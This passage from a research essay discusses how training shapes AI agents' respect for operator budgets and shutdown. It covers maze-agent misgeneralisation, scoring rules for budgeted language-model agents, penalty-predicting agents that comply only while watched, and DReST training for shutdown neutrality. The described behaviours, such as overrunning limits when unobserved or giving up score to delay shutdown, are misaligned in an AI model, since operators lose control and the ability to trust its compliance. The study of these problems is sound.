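A network that learned to find cheese in mazes suggests that it can be misleading to picture training as two separate stages. In that picture, reward first eliminates every agent that earns less than the maximum, and then inductive bias, including the effect of earlier training, selects among those left.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied what a network had learnt after Langosco and colleagues trained it with the cheese somewhere in the top-right corner region. In the version they examined most closely, the cheese could be on any free square in a 5-by-5 region, so going to the corner usually wasn't enough to earn the reward. If training selected strictly for reward before anything else, it should have eliminated "go to the corner" and left "go to the cheese".

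Neither of these emerged. Mini and colleagues placed the cheese outside the training region in over 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, and in many of the others it headed for the top right. Its choice wasn't random, since three measurements of distance predicted it 82.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after allowing for the length of the path. An agent that simply planned for reward would consider only the length of the path, because walls make straight-line distance irrelevant to how soon it arrives.

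*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the researchers' original blog post on the same network, rules out too little training as the explanation. It describes a maze in which the agent came within three squares of the cheese and still headed for the corner. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese's position. Changing one of 32,768 internal values often sent the agent to a different part of the maze. The network seems to contain several tendencies whose strength depends on the situation.

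Inductive bias must do more than break exact ties in reward, though the tie-breaker picture has a reasonable defence. With the cheese in the training region, the agent reaches it essentially every time. "Head for the top right, then take any cheese nearby" earns full reward in training, just as "go to the cheese" does, so reward didn't distinguish between them. But this defence works only if the candidates are complete policies rather than single goals, because the corner tendency wouldn't have earned full reward by itself. Even with complete policies, a strict rule of reward first would select a network that had memorised a perfect route through every training maze over one with a general skill that occasionally fails, yet networks usually learn the general skill.

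The central claim about limits still holds, because neither the missing update term for step 6 nor the identifiability theorems depend on how reward and bias combine. But we can no longer assume that training will produce one of the five agents at the machine. It could instead produce an agent that no single attitude to limits describes well, because it stops when the last thing it read was the operator's budget and carries on when a user has just asked for more.

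Reward may also favor one of two representations before they come to earn equal reward. Suppose a language-model agent plans in one of two ways early in training. Half the time, it plans for the limit the operator has stated and earns 9 units. The other half, it plans for as long as it thinks it can keep going, guesses nine steps, and earns 5. Reward strengthens the first way until the agent's guesses improve, and by then respect for the operator's limit may have an advantage that nothing later removes. The opposite could happen if the agent stops a step early whenever it thinks about the operator's limit and so earns only 6 units, while accurate guesses about the timer earn 9.

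So a developer who looks only at rewards from the end of training, when every attempt earns 9, can miss the earlier period when reward did make a difference. The developer could look for that period by saving copies of the agent throughout training and testing each one with the timer broken. If early copies stopped at the stated limit and later ones ran past it, or the reverse, the developer would know to examine the stage of training where the behaviour changed.

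## What changes when training lets the agent cross the limit

Breaking the timer in a test shows what an agent would do past its limit, while breaking it during training can also change what the agent does there. For the agent to learn to stop, crossing the limit must score lower than stopping, and some scoring rules don't ensure that.

### Four scoring rules

Suppose the machine has to fill an order for 12 units, and the reward is 1 for a filled order and 0 otherwise. The stated limit is 5 steps, in which the agent can make at most 9 units. With a sixth step it could make 12, by using two steps for upgrades and four for production. So the agent can earn the reward only by crossing the limit.

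Lamb and colleagues compare eleven scoring rules for agents with budgets. Four of them treat this choice differently:

| Rule | At the limit | Stops after step 5, order unfilled | Fills the order at step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trunc | the software ends the episode | 0 | impossible |
| Gate | the agent may continue | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | the agent may continue | 0 | −1 |
| GRPO-Std | the agent may continue | 0 | 1 |

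GRPO-Std rewards crossing the limit whenever extra steps help solve the task. Under Gate, the agent gets the same score whether it crosses or gives up, and only Gate-Neg gives it a reason to stop.

If the order is for 9 units, Gate discourages crossing the limit, since an agent that wastes a step and fills the order at step 6 gets 0 instead of 1. Trunc discourages the same waste, because it cuts the agent off before the order is complete. As long as an interrupted attempt earns nothing, Gate and Trunc give every attempt the same score.

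Gate also adds terms to the update for actions past the limit. But once an agent is over budget, its score is 0 whatever it does next, so these terms cancel out on average. Gate and Trunc should therefore change an agent in the same direction.

Some of the other rules also penalize crossing the limit when the task has already failed. Sigmoid-Gate subtracts a penalty that grows with the size of the overrun, so at one and a half times the budget a success earns 0.54 and a failure −0.46. Dual combines a penalty based on the size of the overrun with a second penalty for any overrun. The second penalty rises while agents exceed a given budget in more than 5% of attempts and falls when they exceed it less often.

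### Testing agents without the cut-off

Lamb and colleagues trained the 4-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of the language model Qwen3.5. They budgeted steps, tokens or API calls (requests to the apps) in AppWorld, the simulated set of everyday apps. They budgeted turns in BabyAI, a small grid world described in text. Each agent trained in one environment with one kind of budget, at six different budget values.

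In the test of natural compliance, each agent attempted 168 new AppWorld tasks four times at every budget. An agent that overspent received a message giving the size of the overrun and could carry on, up to a general cap of 40 turns for the larger model and 50 for the smaller. The agents could therefore overrun, though not always by much. With a stated budget of 36 steps, the larger model had room for only four more.

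The order for 12 units helps to explain why Gate-Neg agents generally complied best. Agents trained under the stronger penalty rules complied better than both the untrained models and GRPO-Std, but no rule produced perfect compliance across all budgets and settings. Lamb and colleagues plot natural compliance for Trunc as curves, but they don't give numbers in the text or compare it with the other rules there. Their written results therefore support using penalties to teach compliance, but don't establish how often agents trained only under cut-offs fail to stop.

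They do report success within the budget. At each budget, they measured how far each agent's success rate fell short of the best agent's, then averaged these shortfalls over the eight combinations of model, environment and budget type.

| Rule | Average shortfall from the best, in percentage points | Budgets at which it came within 2 points of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Trunc | 7.56 | 20.5% |
| Gate-Neg | 6.00 | 26.0% |
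| Gate | 3.33 | 39.8% |
| Dual | 2.92 | 38.8% |

Lamb and colleagues attribute Gate's advantage over Trunc to the training signal from actions past the budget. The terms from those actions cancel only on average, and the training procedure discards some low-scoring material, which could stop them from cancelling. Chance may also contribute, because most comparisons use one training run per rule and setting. When Lamb and colleagues repeated one of the other rules with three random seeds, success rates differed by around ten points at intermediate budgets. These figures count only tasks that an agent finished in time, so they measure how well it plans within a budget, which it can do without any objection to exceeding that budget.

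The agents did learn to plan. The larger model trained under Gate made about 1.9 API calls per step with a budget of 10 steps, and about 1.5 or 1.6 with a budget of 32. GRPO-Std agents made about one call per step at every budget. An agent that predicts the limit and an agent that values complying with it would both fit more calls into each step when they had fewer steps.

### What natural compliance can't separate

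Even exact compliance figures for Trunc would not show why an agent stopped. The test removes the cut-off without telling the agent, which sees the same countdown as in training and the same instruction to stay strictly within the budget. An agent that predicts the limit would therefore still expect the cut-off.

Such an agent has good reason to finish early. In AppWorld, the action that ends an episode uses budget, so the agent has to submit while it has enough left. If it submits early for this reason, the test counts it as naturally compliant. A failure to comply is ambiguous too, because an agent that values its budget may still misjudge how much a task will use, as the models in BAGEN often did.

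The failed cut-off would be a better test here if the researchers looked only at tasks the agent can't finish in time. On those tasks, a compliance-valuing agent should submit an incomplete solution or give up, while a limit-predicting agent should use the extra steps.

When Gate and Gate-Neg agents overspent, they generally did so by comparatively little, which suggests that something besides reward affects what agents do after crossing the limit. Neither rule distinguishes a small overrun from a large one, so reward gave the agents no reason to stop soon after crossing. They may have been close to finishing, or the habit of hurrying may have carried over. The general cap on turns also limits how large an overrun can be.

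Agents trained in AppWorld with step budgets remained more compliant than the untrained models and GRPO-Std agents on 417 harder tasks, some involving apps they hadn't used. The improvement also held without further training in ASTRA, a separate set of 3,116 personal-assistant tasks. Agents trained with Gate-Neg remained among the most compliant in both. But the researchers kept the countdown and the instruction about the budget from training. The results are therefore good evidence that training can teach a general skill of working within budgets, but much weaker evidence about what an agent does when it knows that overspending has no consequences.

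Lamb and colleagues also didn't test the countdown and the advice in the prompt separately from the reward, and they used only one family of models. They conclude that a strict budget still requires a cut-off.

### Predicting a penalty instead of a cut-off

An agent can also predict a penalty for crossing. If every crossing in training lowers the score, an agent can stay within its limit because it cares about the limit or because it expects the penalty. Both kinds of agent get the same score, so the original problem seems to return, with a reliable penalty in place of a reliable cut-off.

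The machine example shows how much the penalty achieves before that happens. Suppose the agent knows from the start that the timer won't stop it until step 9. The score is the number of units made, but any action after step 5 reduces it to 0.

| Agent | Score in training | If crossing stops costing anything |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-valuing | 9 | stops after step 5 |
| Compliance-valuing | 9 | stops after step 5 |
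| Time-bounded | 9 if it happens to stop, otherwise 0 | still indifferent after step 5 |
| Habit-driven | 9 once it has learnt to stop | probably repeats what it learnt |
| Limit-predicting | 0 | upgrades four times, 25 units |
| Penalty-predicting | 9 | upgrades four times, 25 units |

The limit-predicting agent makes 25 units and scores 0, so training now selects against it, which could never happen while the timer always worked. Stopping doesn't conflict with the time-bounded agent's goal, and training can strengthen whatever inclines it to stop without changing that goal. The habit-driven agent can learn to stop as a sixth move.

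A new agent, the penalty-predicting agent, wants as many units as possible to count towards its score and predicts that none will count if it crosses the limit. It therefore makes 9 units and stops, as the compliance-valuing agent does. If it learns that every unit will count from now on, it uses all nine steps.

More training can't favour an agent that values the limit over one that only predicts penalties, as long as the predictions are accurate. Reward can teach an agent not to cross the limit only in episodes where crossing lowers the reward, and an agent that predicts penalties accurately already stops in those episodes. A developer could announce that overruns won't be penalised and then penalise them anyway. This would lower the score of an agent that believed the announcement, but the agent might learn to distrust such announcements instead. It would then stop at the limit in more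 situations, but only while it suspected a penalty.

The objection is right that a penalty doesn't identify the agent's motive, but with a penalty, an agent that doesn't value the limit needs a more specific goal to behave well in training. A limit-predicting agent needs only an ordinary goal about its task, such as making units. A penalty gives that agent no reason to stop, because it lowers a score in the training software without changing how many units the machine has made. To behave well in training, the agent would have to care about its score or a consequence of a low score, such as retraining that might change its goal. The reward-seekers discussed earlier fit this description, so how serious the objection is depends largely on how readily training produces agents like them.

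How the developer applies the penalty also matters. Suppose the software deletes everything the agent made whenever it crosses the limit. An agent that wants only units now has a reason to stop at the limit, because crossing it would leave the agent with none. The plain limit-predicting agent becomes a penalty-predicting one without caring about its score, and if the deletions end, it will overrun. The developer can avoid this by applying the penalty only to the score, not to the agent's surroundings. In Lamb and colleagues' experiments, the message after an overrun reports how far the agent has gone over and doesn't mention a lower score.

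### How many crossings training needs

Leaving aside the penalty-predicting agent, a developer might hope that letting the timer fail in a few training episodes would rule out the limit-predicting one. The older experiments on the coin game are encouraging. Moving the coin in 2% of levels had a large effect, and Langosco and colleagues found that more randomisation helped further. When Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of each level, it still learned to collect coins anywhere.

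An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, an agent trained only with the coin at the end collected it in 59.13% of levels where its position was random. The study suggests that this agent may have picked up many of the coins in passing. Langosco and colleagues allowed for this by calculating how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Natural compliance needs a similar baseline, namely how often an agent would finish within the same budget if none were stated. Otherwise, an agent that happens to work quickly could appear to respect its budget.

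Two per cent isn't a general threshold. In Langosco and colleagues' maze, the cheese appeared at random within a region around the top-right corner, and the agents kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tested three further tasks. In two of them, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third, about 1% was enough.

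Episodes in which the timer fails can be too rare to matter. Suppose the timer fails in 1% of episodes, the agent can tell at the start, and crossing scores 0. An agent that always stops after step 5 averages 9. A limit-predicting agent earns 9 when the timer works and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 8.91. If training accepts any policy within 1% of the best average, it can end with either agent. The study's first theorem shows more generally that training that tolerates a small loss can accept an agent with the wrong goal if the distinguishing situations are rarer than that tolerance. The theorem proves that such an agent exists, not that training will produce it.

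*Regret* is the difference between the best possible score in a situation and the score the agent gets. Ordinary training maximises the average score, whereas *minimax regret* training aims to minimise the agent's worst regret. For the limit-predicting agent, regret is 0 when the timer works and 9 when it fails. An algorithm that selects episodes for high regret would therefore give this agent only episodes with a broken timer until it learned to stop. By the second theorem, a policy whose worst regret is close to the minimum must perform almost optimally under any mixture of the available situations, however rare some of them were originally.

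The algorithms estimate regret and store the levels where it seems highest. In a maze where the cheese usually lay in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded when only 1% of levels had it elsewhere. Ordinary training needed about ten times as many. A method that could only replay earlier levels couldn't help if no distinguishing level appeared, which is the case with an always-enforced limit. But a method that also edits levels succeeded even with no such levels in the original training set, when its edits could move the cheese away from the corner. For a limit, the equivalent edit would be disabling the timer.

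Regret is hard to estimate when nobody knows the best possible score. One estimator used the highest score the agent had ever achieved in a level. In a game about collecting keys to open chests, agents rarely got a high score by chance in the distinguishing levels, so the estimated regret for those levels was low, and the most flexible method did worse than ordinary training. The same could happen with a tight budget. Under Gate, if no attempt has ever solved a task in time, an agent that overruns appears to lose nothing. Under Gate-Neg, a single attempt that stopped in time would show that overrunning lowers the score by 1.

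The theorems also assume that the reward is correct in the distinguishing situations. If a developer disables the timer but forgets to penalise late steps, an algorithm that selects for high regret would concentrate on episodes where the timer is disabled and teach agents to run past the limit.

A developer decides how often the coin moves, but an agent with a budget largely decides how often it crosses the limit. Early in training, it may cross often, providing many examples. As it learns to comply, the examples disappear, so it could keep a disposition to cross in some unusual situation that it never meets again in training. The developer would have to keep creating situations in which crossing is tempting.

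None of this removes the penalty-predicting agent. It stops whenever crossing would lower its score, so its regret is 0 whether or not the timer works, and an algorithm that looks for high regret will find none.

### Rewarding indifference to length

A different approach is to train an agent not to care how long it runs. Elliott Thornley proposed this to keep agents from resisting shutdown. The agent should have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. For example, it should prefer making 25 units in nine steps to making 20 in nine steps, but have no preference between making 25 units in nine steps and making 9 in five.

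Thornley and colleagues tested DReST, a reward designed to produce such agents, on simple agents in a small grid (*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, 2025). Cullen, Garland and colleagues extended it to neural networks and language models (*Towards Shutdownable Agents*, 2026). They define preference by behaviour, so an agent has no preference between two options if it chooses between them at random.

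DReST places the agent in the same situation many times and lowers its reward for repeatedly choosing the same length. The agent can't see or remember its earlier choices, so it can't simply alternate. In run number *i*, the reward is

λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*.

Here *c* is what the agent achieves, *m* is the most it could achieve in a run of the length it chose, *k* is the number of lengths the agent can choose from, and *a* is how many times it has chosen that length before. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1.

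Suppose the machine has a button that extends the run from 5 steps to 9, and pressing it sacrifices nothing. Making 9 units in the short run and making 25 in the long run both give *c*/*m* = 1, so neither length has an advantage in itself. With λ at 0.9, an agent that always chooses the same length earns a total reward of about 15.9 over 32 runs, while one that tosses a coin each time earns about 32.7 on average. Always pressing the button earns the same total as never pressing it, so training discourages both wanting more time and wanting to stop. Thornley and colleagues proved that a policy earns the maximum expected reward only if it chooses evenly between the lengths and does as well as possible in each.

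Here, "as well as possible" means as well as possible in a run of that length. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that usefulness is measured relative to the length of the run. An agent that makes 9 units in five steps gets the maximum usefulness score, even if it could have pressed the button and made 25.

The main aim is *neutrality*, rather than random choice about a free button. Neutrality means roughly that the agent never gives anything up to change the chances of a longer or shorter run. Together with some other conditions, POST implies neutrality. Suppose a run at the machine will probably last 5 steps but might last 9, and the agent can give up 4 units to make 9 more likely. Doing so leaves it with fewer units whichever length occurs, so a neutral agent refuses.

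Thornley's argument that the agent won't give up resources for extra time applies when both lengths remain possible whatever it does, which is the more realistic case. If the agent could instead choose between exactly 5 steps with 9 units and exactly 9 steps with 21, POST would have it choose at random, so it would sometimes give up resources for the extra time.

An October 2026 update of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports the latest results on language models. The researchers had found that the order of the options partly explained some earlier results, so they randomised it. They also used larger models and had them reason before answering. They trained four models, including Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b, on 2,048 task descriptions. In most of these, the model chose between an early and a late shutdown, and between good and poor work.

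On new tasks, the DReST models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality, where 1 means an even split between the lengths and 0 means always choosing the same one. A consistent split of about 76 to 24 would score 0.8. Copies trained with an ordinary reward scored below 0.06. All the models nearly always chose the better work for whichever length they had picked.

The researchers then tested something closer to the extension for sale. In one example, a model summarising a legal case has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, when its work would score 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, when it would score 9. It can write a script that raises the chance of a late shutdown to 75%, but doing so lowers its score by 2 in either case. Writing the script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, yet a neutral agent would decline. The share of answers that gave up score to influence shutdown was 5 to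 20 percentage points lower with DReST than with ordinary training, and 17 to 27 points lower when there was less to gain.

Training had included only choices whose outcomes were certain, so these reductions show that the models carried some, but not all, of their neutrality into a new kind of choice. However, the models were choosing between written options, and an agent in the middle of a long task might not recognise a request for more time as the same kind of choice.

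The objection about predicted penalties also applies to DReST. An agent that wants as much reward as possible, and understands the rule, will also choose its run lengths at random. It would have no reason to keep doing so if it learned that repeating a length no longer reduced its reward. Defining preference by choice doesn't answer the objection, because it leaves open whether the agent will choose at random when it expects to be rewarded differently. The test with the legal case covers a new situation, but it can't show why a model declined to pay.

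A neutral agent may also exceed a limit. If the timer fails and the run will last nine steps whatever the agent does, the agent can't choose its length. It upgrades four times and makes 25 units, even though the operator's stated limit is still 5. Thornley's proposal is meant to stop an agent from accepting a loss to disable the timer, so an operator who relies on it still needs a timer that works.
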